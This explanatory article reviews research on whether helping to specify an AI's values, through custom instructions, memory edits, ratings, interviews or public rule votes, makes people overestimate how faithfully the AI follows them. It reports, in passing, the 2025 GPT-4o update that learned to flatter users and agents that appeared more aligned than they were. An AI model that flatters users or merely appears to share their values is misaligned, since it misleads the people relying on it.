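# Whether helping to specify an AI's values makes people trust it more than they should

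## What it means to specify an AI's values and to trust the result too much

Value elicitation is any procedure that asks people what they value so that an AI can follow it. Many chatbot users now take part by writing standing instructions, correcting the profile a system keeps of them, rating its answers, or answering interview questions that a developer uses to build an AI that acts for them. Members of the public have also voted on rules for AI systems that other people will use. Participation is a person's own contribution to any of these procedures. Researchers disagree about how participation affects trust, particularly whether people who helped specify an AI's values come to overestimate how closely it follows them.

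For example, suppose a man wants an assistant to handle his routine correspondence. It shows him a page about his values, drawn from earlier chats, and he corrects it, replacing "generous" with "gives readily to family and seldom to organisations". He then tests it with three questions about money, asking whether he should renew a magazine subscription, answer a charity's appeal, and lend his nephew the money for a train ticket. The assistant answers all three as he would have, so he lets it reply to his email without asking him. A week later his sister writes to ask whether their mother can stay with him for a month after an operation, and the assistant replies to that too, although he never tested it on questions about his time or his home.

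Like most people, he asked a model some questions and used its answers to form expectations about questions he had not asked. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) treats this habit as a function that can be measured. But three good answers are weak evidence. An assistant that agreed with him on only six money questions in ten would still get three in a row right about 22 percent of the time ($0.6^3 \approx 0.22$), and that figure covers only questions about money. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes it as a fallacy of composition to infer from success on a narrow task that a model is competent at tasks that need untested abilities. That is perhaps a little harsh on him, since good answers about money are some evidence that the profile is sound, but he cannot tell how strong that evidence is.

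### Forms of participation

The simplest way to help specify an AI's values is to write instructions that the system applies to every conversation. ChatGPT users can write up to 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans and 5,000 on the other paid plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, and can rewrite the instructions at any time. They have full control over the wording but much less over its effect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks instructions from different sources. Users cannot override its hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, but they can change defaults such as tone. OpenAI also acknowledges there that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave, partly because no training process can cover every situation. A user who writes "put my family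 before my work" still has to guess how the model will apply that when a work deadline falls on a relative's birthday.

Users who correct an AI's profile of them start from a draft they didn't write. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how, in the current version of ChatGPT, a background process goes through past chats and composes the memory, and the user sees a summary that they can correct or add to. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that this summary may omit details the model can still use, and that the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original chat or file in place. So a user can fix every line of the summary without changing some of what shapes the answers. OpenAI's example of checking whether the model follows preferences is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones. This is a fair test of memory but an easy test of values, because nobody disputes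 which foods a vegetarian wants left out.

Rating answers usually gives a person less influence than they might suppose. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a program that scores answers and thereby steers training. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

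$$\Pr(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and maps zero to one half. Most reward models pool everybody's comparisons into a single score, as Xu, Wei and colleagues note in *PerSPL* (2026). Suppose one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one, the example in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). The two scores come out roughly equal, the model is indifferent, and neither user gets what they asked for. Personal reward models exist, but they have little to work with. When Xu and colleagues gave their method 25 comparisons from each user of a chatbot-rating site, it predicted 83.0 percent of those users' other choices, against 80.3 percent for a pooled model. Tailoring the score to the individual was worth less than three points.

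The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give users a less direct influence on a model's values. In April 2025 OpenAI added these votes to the several signals used to train an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter and agree with people. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed the votes, which can favour agreeable answers. Users who clicked had influenced the model, partly by teaching it to please them.

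An interview gives a person the most say over an AI that represents only them. It produces a preference agent, an AI that uses a description of the person to advise, answer or act as they would. Typically a language model drafts the description from a questionnaire, the person corrects it in conversation, and the agent then answers a few trial questions while the person watches. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) used three trial questions for agents dealing with household energy. If an answer is wrong, the person explains why, and the explanation is added to the description. The interview does not change the underlying model, and its organiser normally picks the trial questions.

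Each person has the least influence when many people help write the rules. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot or proposed their own, in the exercise behind Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Two years later OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts without ever seeing the rules. Researchers and a reasoning model then inferred changes to the Model Spec from the rankings, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) lists as a limitation that nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. A participant could reasonably feel consulted, but would have little reason to conclude that ChatGPT now shares their views.

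### Fidelity, confidence and the gap between them

Fidelity is how often an AI decides as the person would, measured on held-out scenarios, which are test cases that were not used to build or correct it. The scenarios must be held out because if the man in the example had disliked the answer about his nephew, rewritten the profile and asked again, a good second answer would have shown only that the correction had taken effect. The person should also give their own decision before seeing the AI's, or they may simply go along with it.

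Confidence is the fidelity a person believes the AI has. A researcher can measure it in the same units as fidelity by asking the person how many of the next hundred decisions the AI would make as they would. Reliance is acting on an AI's output or letting it act, which is different from saying one trusts it. Some people put their assistant's fidelity at 90 percent and still read every email before it goes out, while others constantly complain about their assistant and let it send everything. Overtrust is confidence or reliance that exceeds fidelity.

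Buy-in is the willingness to accept and use a system because one had a fair say in it. It does not require believing that the system is accurate. A voter with buy-in, for example, accepts the result of an election her candidate lost without believing that the winner agrees with her. Studies that ask only whether participants "trust" or "would use" a system can easily confuse buy-in with belief in the system's accuracy.

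People who grow more confident in an AI after helping to specify its values are not necessarily mistaken, because their help may have improved it. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personal reward model given one rated pair of answers per user predicted that user's choices about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With three pairs it reached 73 percent, so a 13-point rise in a user's confidence over those ratings would have been justified. The fourth pair added nothing (72.5 percent), so a user whose confidence kept rising with further ratings would have been mistaken.

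Nor can one simply take the gap between confidence and fidelity among participants and blame participation for it. People overrate AI without having helped to build it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in chatbots' answers with how often the answers were correct, and on multiple-choice questions people mostly erred by believing the models more accurate than they were. The models in that experiment are old now, but there is no reason to assume that the gap has since gone to zero. The quantity of interest is the part of the gap that participation itself adds, which is inflation:

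$$\text{inflation} = (C_1 - F_1) - (C_0 - F_0)$$

Here $C$ is confidence and $F$ is fidelity, with subscript 1 for people who took part and 0 for people who did not. The second group also needs an AI to judge, such as one whose profile came from the same questionnaire but which they could not correct. People should be assigned to the groups at random, since those who volunteer to shape an AI may well have trusted it more to begin with.

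Some invented numbers:

| | Without participation | With participation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60% | 85% |
| Fidelity | 55% | 65% |
| Gap | 5 points | 20 points |

Inflation is $20 - 5 = 15$ points. Participation improved the AI's fidelity, since it now decides as the person would in 65 cases out of 100 instead of 55. But confidence rose by 25 points while fidelity rose by 10, which gives the same 15-point difference. A researcher who measured only fidelity would call the procedure a success, and one who measured only the final gap would wrongly attribute to participation the 5 points of overtrust that existed beforehand.

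Inflation and overtrust can each occur without the other. If both groups have 80 percent confidence in an AI with 60 percent fidelity, everyone overtrusts it, but participation isn't the cause. If non-participants instead have 40 percent confidence in an AI with 60 percent fidelity, and participants are at 65 percent on both measures, inflation is 20 points, higher than in the table, yet the participants' trust is exactly right. A figure for inflation is therefore hard to interpret without the participants' final gap between confidence and fidelity.

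### Measuring perceived alignment

Most researchers ask people whether they feel that the system understands them or shares their values, and few ask for confidence as a percentage. Until recently, each research team wrote its own questions. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then interviewed each of them for two hours about what an AI had inferred about them. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, although the AI predicted their answers to a standard values questionnaire only moderately well. These two results don't measure quite the same thing, since people can think AI is capable of understanding values in general and still find its guesses about themselves mediocre.

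In October 2026, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues published a standard questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They define perceived value alignment as how closely a person thinks an AI's values, goals and preferences agree with their own, after interacting with the AI and observing its behaviour. They collected 1,429 questions from earlier studies, cut them to 274, and had seven experts judge their relevance, which left 106. Then 607 people each rated an AI in one of six scenarios, among them a self-driving car, a household robot and a travel-planning chatbot. Statistical analysis of their answers showed two clusters. The researchers trimmed the list to 13 questions and found the same pattern in a new sample of 259 people.

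Eight items concern value understanding, for example whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". Five concern value manifestation, meaning whether what the system did reflected what the user wanted. These five are all negatively worded ("led me away from what I wanted"), so researchers reverse the answers before scoring. Each answer runs from 1 to 5, each cluster's score is the average of its items, and the overall score is the average of the two cluster scores. Hegemann and colleagues provide no norms, so a score of 3.8 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another system or another group.

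Scores on the scale do change with a system's behaviour. People who read about a travel assistant that planned a trip to London, Ontario, for someone who wanted London, England, rated it much lower on manifestation (by 0.96 standard deviations) and somewhat lower on understanding (by 0.45) than other readers rated one that got the city right. But that mistake was obvious. The man whose assistant passed three questions about money would presumably rate it highly on both clusters, whether it was about to answer his sister well or badly. None of the 13 items covers how often the system would decide as the user would in a new case, and the scoring doesn't compare the user's impression with a record of what the system does.

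Hegemann and colleagues say they measure only perception. They warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to appear understanding, and they want behavioural measures used alongside the scale. They also argue that the perception of alignment generalises beyond the situations a study has tested, which they consider an advantage of the scale because AI agents will act in situations no study can cover. The perception surely does generalise, but it is disputed whether fidelity generalises with it. Researchers also cannot subtract fidelity from the score, because a score from 1 to 5 is not a percentage. A study that used the scale alone could show that participation makes an AI seem better aligned, but not whether that impression was warranted.

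### Three views of what participation does

On one view, participation creates unearned confidence, because people feel understood when they have supplied the words, and their confidence rises more than fidelity does. On another, it gives people good grounds for confidence, because those who wrote and corrected a specification know what is in it, have improved it, and have had a voice, meaning a chance to state their view before a decision. On a third, participation has little effect on confidence or even lowers it, because people who work closely with an AI's picture of them also see its mistakes.

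## The view that taking part creates unearned confidence

People who correct an AI's description of them can see the correction made and then get a better answer to their next question. Those who think participation creates unearned confidence argue that this experience makes people more confident in the AI than it should. Their most direct evidence is Fell's July 2026 study of household energy agents. Twelve people in the UK helped build agents to answer for them, and then the people and the agents separately answered new questions.

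### How the participants built their agents

Few people have settled opinions about electricity tariffs, so it is hard for them to tell whether an agent is reporting their preference or supplying one. Fell chose the topic partly for this reason. He recruited through Prolific, a paid online panel. Of the 112 people who answered a screening survey, 72 were interested in the main study, 36 were invited and 12 finished. Five of the 12 used a language model every day, and two had tried one only once or twice.

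Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5, running inside Microsoft's Copilot, turned the answers into a profile that addressed the person as "you". Almost everyone liked this draft before editing it. The profiles tended to be flattering, and some people felt they ought to object. One woman wasn't sure she was calm and emotionally stable, and a man whose profile described him as environmentally responsible said that whether he really was "is another matter". More often, people added things, such as one woman who wanted her agent to know that she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows.

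Most of the correcting and all of the testing took place in a video interview of up to an hour. Once the profile looked right, the participant talked through up to three scenarios. In one, a supplier offered households a third off their annual bill if they accepted a limit on their supply between 4pm and 7pm on winter weekdays. The limit was too low to run a cooker, a kettle or electric heating. Another was about whether people on certain benefits should get cheaper energy (a "social tariff"), and whether its price should vary with the time of day. The last was about turning the heating down on a very cold evening to help the grid. For the final four participants, this was replaced by a scenario about accepting more power cuts in return for a lower bill.

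Copilot produced the agent's answer only after the participant had given theirs, and the two appeared side by side. When the answers were far apart, Fell gave Copilot both of them and the participant's comments, had it revise the profile and, if there was time, ran the same scenario again. Sometimes a small change to the profile was enough, but some agents did not rule out a social tariff until the profile stated outright that the person preferred other ways of helping people with their bills.

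Fell classed eight of the 12 participants' closing verdicts as positive, two as middling and two as critical. A few people volunteered percentages for how much the agent had captured. One woman said 99 percent, a man said 90 to 95, and another woman said 80. These figures are about as close as the study comes to measuring confidence. In the follow-up survey, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that the final agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

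### How the agents did on new questions

The same survey contained five new scenarios set in 2035, which the agents answered separately. Some participants' agents took the same side as they did in all or almost all of the scenarios, while other participants' agents almost never did. There was only one case in which one was strongly in favour and the other strongly against.

The agents did best where the participants agreed with one another, for instance on whether households should be able to pay to escape a blackout. A good score on such a question is little evidence that an agent can represent a particular person, because an agent that ignored its profile and gave everyone the popular answer would also score well. If 11 people out of 12 oppose a proposal, that agent matches 11 of them, and if they split evenly it matches six. Fell makes the same point, that alignment was better when the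 profile mattered less.

On questions that divided people, the agents still resembled one another. Three questions allowed the answer "neither support nor oppose", which some people chose but no agent did. The agents were also much more likely than people to support or oppose something strongly. When asked what discount they wanted on a school's spare solar power, from nothing to 10p a unit, people gave widely varying figures, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. The agents gave reasons based on principles such as choice and transparency, while people talked about family members and what they did in the evenings.

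The worst results came from a proposal to slow all electric-car charging by a quarter during long spells of low renewable generation. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. People worried that they might need the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about managing the grid. The interviews had not covered cars, so the profiles contained nothing specific about them, and in such cases the agents tended to appeal to the person's "core values". The agents also leaned towards supporting proposals elsewhere in the survey, but less strongly.

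Corrections could also introduce errors. One participant had opposed social tariffs in the interview, and the profile recorded this. In a new scenario, people on benefits could get a cheaper tariff if they let the supplier control when their heating ran. The agent opposed this, citing the participant's preference for other kinds of help, but the participant was neutral. The correction had turned an opinion about one proposal into a rule. Copilot had already been told to make revisions that reflected general patterns in how the person thought, so better instructions might not have prevented this.

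Fell could test only one model, but the sameness is not limited to that model. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform where agents interview their users and then join policy discussions for them. They scored how similar the opinions in a discussion were to one another, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without consulting their users, averaged 0.745. Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and these averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), and longer profiles did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. These results don't measure whether the agents agreed with their users, but they fit the car-charging result, in that agents without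 information on a topic seem to fall back on the model's own view.

More information about a person doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a study of AI "twins" built from more than 500 answers per person. The twins' responses correlated with the person's own at only 0.20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation, and the twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual.

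### The "overtrust engine"

Fell argues that several ordinary tendencies combined to make the participants trust their agents too much, and calls the combination an "overtrust engine". One part of it is that people saw few tests, and most of those ended happily. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a faithful agent decides as its owner would 90 percent of the time and a poor one 60 percent. Three good answers at the first attempt would then be real evidence of faithfulness:

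$$\frac{P(\text{three good answers} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{three good answers} \mid \text{poor})} = \frac{0.9^3}{0.6^3} \approx 3.4$$

Three good answers are 3.4 times as likely to come from a faithful agent as from a poor one. But if someone rewrites the profile after every bad answer and asks again until the answer is good, nearly every agent finishes with three good answers, and the ratio falls to about 1. A participant who mainly remembers how the interview ended has therefore forgotten the useful evidence, which was in the first attempts.

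Another part of this confidence comes from the tendency to read general statements as personal ones, known as the Barnum or Forer effect. A preference for any new tariff to be clear and optional, for example, will suit nearly everyone. Fell suggests that co-design may strengthen the effect, because people can see their personal details going in. One woman was pleased that her agent's output included a concern about losing the use of the cooker, "which I did actually mention". Copilot was prompted to reuse participants' phrases and imitate their way of speaking, so some of this recognition was guaranteed. The cooker example shows that the agent kept what she told it, which is useful, but not that it could work out what she hadn't mentioned.

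People also hoped the agent would succeed. They were excited by matches and disappointed by mismatches, which Fell tentatively connects with the IKEA effect, the higher value people place on things they assembled themselves. Participants wanted to look good too. One liked the idea of a social tariff with time-of-day pricing because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer focused instead on how hard it can be for households to change when they use electricity, yet the participant decided that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

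The television example complicates what it means for an agent to match a person. Fell distinguishes three ways they can come to agree: the agent moves towards the person, the person moves towards the agent, or both move. Correcting a profile is supposed to move the agent, but several participants said the agent's answer was better than their own, and some changed their minds. One man who had opposed automated control of his appliances concluded, after reading his agent's answer, that his real objection was to control by a third party and that he would be happy to manage his own usage with smart controls.

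The agent may have helped him understand his own opinion. If he still holds the new view a month later, the agent represents him well and his confidence is justified, but if he drops it soon after the call, he is trusting an agent that reflects something he said once. Fell did not follow up, and the two cases cannot be distinguished on the day of the call.

Yun and colleagues recorded a less ambiguous case in their study of what an AI could infer from a month of chat. One participant had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6 in importance. The AI, answering as him, rated it 2 and explained that he didn't really think about it. Its only evidence was that the subject had never come up, but the participant read the explanation and said it was true.

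### What the study can show about cause

Fell's study gives some idea of confidence and fidelity only among people who took part, so it cannot show how much taking part inflated confidence. Suppose another 12 people had filled in the same survey, read the draft profile and stopped there. They might have been nearly as satisfied, since almost all the actual participants liked the draft before they corrected it. Their agents might also have done worse on the new scenarios. If both were true, the interview would have raised fidelity more than confidence, and participation would have reduced overtrust.

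Some of the proposed causes of overtrust don't require participation. Anyone who reads a flattering profile of themselves may take general statements as personal and prefer the more admirable version of their opinions. These tendencies would raise confidence in both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out when the groups are compared. The argument that participation itself is to blame therefore depends on the repeated tests feeling rigged, on people's attachment to something they helped to make, and on Fell's suggestion that seeing the personal details go in makes general statements more convincing. These are plausible causes, but the study didn't vary any of them.

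The participants may also have been trusting from the start. Most were very positive about being represented by an AI before they had seen one try. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating to AI before a work session were more confident afterwards in what they had produced (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their work as more valid or more complete. People like that would probably have been confident after Fell's interview whatever happened in it.

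Fell acknowledges that the study is too small to estimate how common or how large these effects are. The number of questions was also small, since only five per person had a direction that could match or fail to match. If every agent had a true fidelity of 70 percent, and each question were an independent trial, about one agent in six would still get all five right ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$) and about one in six would get at least three wrong, which is roughly two of each among 12 agents. The wide spread between participants is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that some agents were much better than others.

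It is also hard to say which participants, if any, overtrusted their agents. Fell reports the survey ratings as totals, so they can't be matched to each agent's performance. The one person who strongly disagreed could be the one whose agent did worst. A rating of "strongly agree" also doesn't show how often a participant expected the agent to decide as they would. The woman who put her agent at 80 percent was delighted with it, but she didn't overtrust it if her estimate was right. Some participants may have given high ratings out of politeness to a researcher who had just spent an hour helping them.

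Participants rated their agents after answering the new scenarios themselves but without seeing the agents' answers, so their ratings were forecasts based on the interview. That helps Fell's argument in one way, since a user at home would also have no independent comparison to look at. But the study doesn't show how readily participants would lose trust in their agents if they saw bad results.

The most awkward objection to calling this overtrust comes from Fell, who notes that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift with time and context, so the survey cannot serve as a stable ground truth. Fell therefore declines to say that perceived alignment was high while "real" alignment was low. This seems too generous to the agents. Unsettled opinions would produce disagreements in both directions, but on car charging the disagreements all went one way. Fell's own complaint is about patterns like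 this, which no participant could have seen because each saw only one agent. A government that consulted the 12 agents about charging limits would find more support than if it asked the 12 people.

Before the testing began, every participant preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, so confidence did not, at least at first, mean reliance. Several could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust, and the happy endings might lead them to do so too soon. Most said afterwards that they would be comfortable with companies and government using their agents.

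Fell shows that people can spend an hour carefully correcting and testing an agent, come away thinking highly of it, and have no way to notice where it fails. Whether the correcting and testing caused their high opinion is unknown, and no published study appears to have directly tested whether taking part inflates confidence.

The closest study is probably the one by Yun and colleagues, which at least compared participants' impressions with a measure of agreement. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that a graph of topics from their chats represented their values accurately. When the AI answered a values questionnaire for them on a six-point scale, it matched their answer exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Random answers would match exactly about 17 percent of the time and come within one point 33 to 50 percent of the time, so the AI had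 learned something, but not much. Participants didn't trust everything they saw, though, as 15 of the 20 preferred the chart of values from their own questionnaire to the AI's version in a blind comparison. They also hadn't set out to specify anything, only to chat with an AI that was meant to feel like a friend, and the study again had no group that didn't take part.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget through three procedures. They argued their own case in a discussion with AI agents, gave an interview to an agent that then argued for them, and gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Having their own agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single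 AI and speaking for themselves, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. Satisfaction and perceived fairness measure buy-in rather than confidence. All three procedures gave people a say, so the experiment cannot show how taking part compares with not taking part.

### People who customise their own chatbots

Fell's participants met their agents in a research interview and did not have to keep using them. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, surveyed 169 people in the US and UK who had already customised a chatbot for themselves, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for practical tasks. Respondents answered open questions about why they had customised it and what had changed. About 70 percent had revised their first attempt.

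Twenty-four percent were partly motivated by wanting an AI they could trust. Some felt they had succeeded, and several were more confident in the answers because they had set the AI's tone, values, sources or boundaries. One had told it to "double check and triple check" its answers against credible sources. Another said a customised system was more than 90 percent accurate. Skjuve and colleagues worry that this trust may be inflated, because a system that behaves better is not necessarily more accurate. Telling a system to check everything three times can easily change how its answers sound without making them more accurate.

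They also suggest that customisation can create "pseudo-autonomy", in which users feel they are shaping the AI while its provider still controls important parts of its behaviour. A user may not be able to tell whether the AI gave a polite, cautious answer because of their instructions or would have done so anyway. If they credit their instructions, they will expect those instructions to work in other cases too.

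Skjuve and colleagues present the inflated trust as speculation. They did not measure whether the customised systems were more accurate, and they had no comparison group because everyone in the sample had chosen to customise. One of their questions was how customising the AI had affected the relationship with it, which tends to encourage people to report an effect. Much of the trust participants described was in the AI's facts and consistency, and someone can trust a chatbot's citations too much while still judging correctly how well it follows their values.

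Some users did not come to believe that the AI was theirs in any deep sense. One wrote that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system". Another tried to stop a model from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions", which does not suggest an illusion of control. About a fifth of users customised the AI partly to get more disagreement and criticism, and a few made it colder or more like a tool because they disliked being treated as its friend.

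Keeping an AI at a distance may not prevent people from trusting it too much. One participant made the AI less friendly to "feel a bit more in control", and that feeling could itself raise confidence. The same person said elsewhere in the survey that using the AI was like a conversation in their own head and that it had become an extension of their thinking.

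## The view that taking part gives good grounds for confidence

Some of the people who customised a chatbot and then trusted it more may have been right to, because they told it things about themselves that the developer didn't know. Defenders of participation often conflate this argument from information with an argument from fairness, which is that people who had a say in a decision have a reason to accept it even if they dislike the result. Only the argument from information supports confidence in the AI.

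### The argument from information

No developer could know that the man with the email assistant gives readily to family and rarely to organisations. Once he has added this to his profile, he can infer, even before testing the assistant, that it probably reflects his values more faithfully than it did.

Organisations that promote public involvement in AI also argue that participants learn from it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) collects their guidance, in which 16 organisations recommend involvement because it increases public understanding and trust. Part of the reasoning is that people who have watched developers build a system can better judge how far to trust it. If so, participation should sometimes lower confidence, because what people learn may be discouraging.

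Telling a system your values gives you grounds to expect it to act as you would only if what you told it is accurate, the system uses it, and it bears on the decisions that matter. People can get their own values wrong. They may report the values they would like to have, or state as a rule something they meant about one case, like the participant in Fell's study whose opposition to one energy tariff led the agent to oppose another. A system can also leave accurate input unused. Correcting ChatGPT's summary of a user doesn't necessarily change the chats behind it, and when a thousand people propose rules, the organisers have to leave out many of the proposals.

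Input that is accurate and used may still bear on only a few decisions. If $q$ is the share of decisions it bears on and $g$ is the average gain in fidelity on those decisions, the overall gain is

$$F_1 - F_0 = q \times g$$

Suppose the man's corrections bear on 30 percent of his decisions and raise the assistant's accuracy on those by 30 percentage points. Overall fidelity rises by 9 points, which justifies an equal rise in his confidence. But he will naturally test the assistant on the subjects he corrected and see a 30-point improvement. Experiments on new cases are needed to find out how large $q$ tends to be.

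### A recommender that learned its users' values

People seem to respond sensibly when an AI has better information about their values, at least if they can watch it work. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), 54 students played a soldier searching a town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a drone estimated the chance that a gunman was inside, and a recommender advised whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. A player who went in without it lost five points of health if there was a gunman.

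Good advice in this game depends on how a person weighs health against time. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, also simulated the task, with equal costs for an injury and a delay. If $w$ is the weight a person puts on health, $1-w$ the weight on time, and $p$ the chance of a gunman, the robot is worth sending when

$$w\,p > 1 - w$$

Someone with a $w$ of 0.8 wants the robot whenever the chance exceeds 25 percent, while someone with a $w$ of 0.6 wants it only above 67 percent. They therefore need opposite advice about a house where the chance is 50 percent.

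Each student played three missions with three versions of the recommender. One treated the student's priorities as identical to its own. Another estimated the student's priorities from their choices but still based its advice on its own. The third, the adaptive version, adopted the priorities it had estimated. In one experiment, the recommender began with no information about people's priorities. The 24 students in that experiment gave the adaptive version an average trust rating of 65 out of 100, against 42 for the version that learned nothing, and followed its advice at 35.6 of the 40 sites, against 28.2. The other 30 students used recommenders that began with a good estimate, based on earlier players. Their average trust was between 71 and 73 for all three versions, and they were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the one that learned nothing. Bhat and Shi suggest that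 the adaptive version's adjustments may have made it harder to predict.

The argument from information predicts this pattern, in which personal input increased trust when the default was poor and did nothing useful when the default already suited most people. The increase was also about the right size, since agreement with the advice rose from 70 to 89 percent of sites, or 19 points, and trust rose by 23. That comparison is rough, because the students weren't forecasting agreement when they rated their trust, and people who trust advice are more likely to take it. Bhat and colleagues think the students chose in much the same way in all three missions. If so, most of the extra agreement came from the recommender.

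The students also felt they performed better with the adaptive version, although their scores did not differ significantly. They had little reason to think it helped them win, though they had good reason to trust it to share their priorities.

Nobody told these 24 students which version of the recommender they had, and they weren't trying to teach it anything. Their trust followed its behaviour over dozens of decisions whose results they saw straight away. That is encouraging about people's judgement, but it doesn't test the effect of feeling that one has taken part, which is what critics of participation worry about. The man whose assistant answers his email doesn't see a series of results like this. Even visible results can mislead. In the simulations, an extremely cautious person paired with an equally cautious recommender ended up with little trust in it. The simulated person judged each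 piece of advice by what happened at that site, where caution often looked like wasted time.

### Why people accept decisions they had a say in

The argument from fairness draws heavily on research on courts. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared trials in which each side presents its own case with trials in which an investigator gathers the evidence for both. People in mock disputes thought the first kind was fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will leave the decision to a judge (outcome control) if they keep control over how they present their case (process control). For AI, process control is a say in how developers build a system, and outcome control is a say over what anyone does with its output.

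Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it helps them get a fair result. If that were the whole explanation, people would not value a say that could not affect the result. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this with students who had to meet a target set by an experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say. The students' sense of control explained only part of the difference.

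Cropanzano (2001) reviews three explanations of why people care about fairness at work: it serves their interests, they learn from it where they stand with the group, and they think it morally right. The last two could explain why people value having a say even when it has no effect. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) reports two experiments in which people appraised their own written work after being promised more or less influence over its evaluation. Those who appreciated the chance to speak tended to think the process fairer.

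AI developers face a temptation to settle their rules before asking the public about them, because they could still seem fairer than a developer that asked nobody.

Research on fair procedures also suggests how buy-in might turn into unearned confidence. Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Allan Lind found in 1998 that having a voice improved people's reactions to a decision mainly when they did not know whether they could trust the person in charge. Their explanation, known as fairness heuristic theory, is that people who lack evidence about whether someone is trustworthy judge by how fairly that person treats them. This is reasonable with a human manager, since one who listens carefully probably decides carefully too. It is less reasonable with an AI, because a company runs the consultation but a model makes the decisions, so a careful consultation is only weak evidence about how the model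 will decide. Users seldom have much direct evidence of whether a model follows the values specified for it, so we would expect them to rely on how fairly they were consulted.

Giving people a say can also backfire. Audrey Korsgaard, David Schweiger and Harry Sapienza (1995) found that members of management teams trusted their leader more, and were more committed to the decision, when the leader showed consideration for their input. This doesn't show that members whose input got less consideration would have been better off without a say. Robert Folger and colleagues came closer to showing that in 1979, when they described a "frustration effect" in which people who had spoken up and then learned that others also found the outcome unfair were more dissatisfied than people who had never had a voice. Similarly, someone who helps specify an AI and later discovers that their input made no difference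 may be angrier than someone who was never asked.

### From many people's views to one system

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave people unusually direct influence over an algorithm for a non-profit service that sends surplus food to organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the service should choose where to send food, either by judging pairs of possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule. When a donation came in, every model ranked the recipients, and the system turned the ranks into points and added them up. Staff saw the resulting recommendations and made the final choice.

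Participants felt confident that their own models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues found that the algorithm improved how the service distributed food. But the recommendations came from all the participants' models together, so a participant could have been right about her own model and still been surprised by where the food went.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used public input to train a language model in 2023. The 1,002 participants broadly matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, though the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 proposed rules before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training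 could not deliver, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, which left 275. The typical participant voted on fewer than 40 of these, and so never gave a view on most of what went into the final document.

To choose among the statements, the organisers sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions and multiplied together the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree:

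$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

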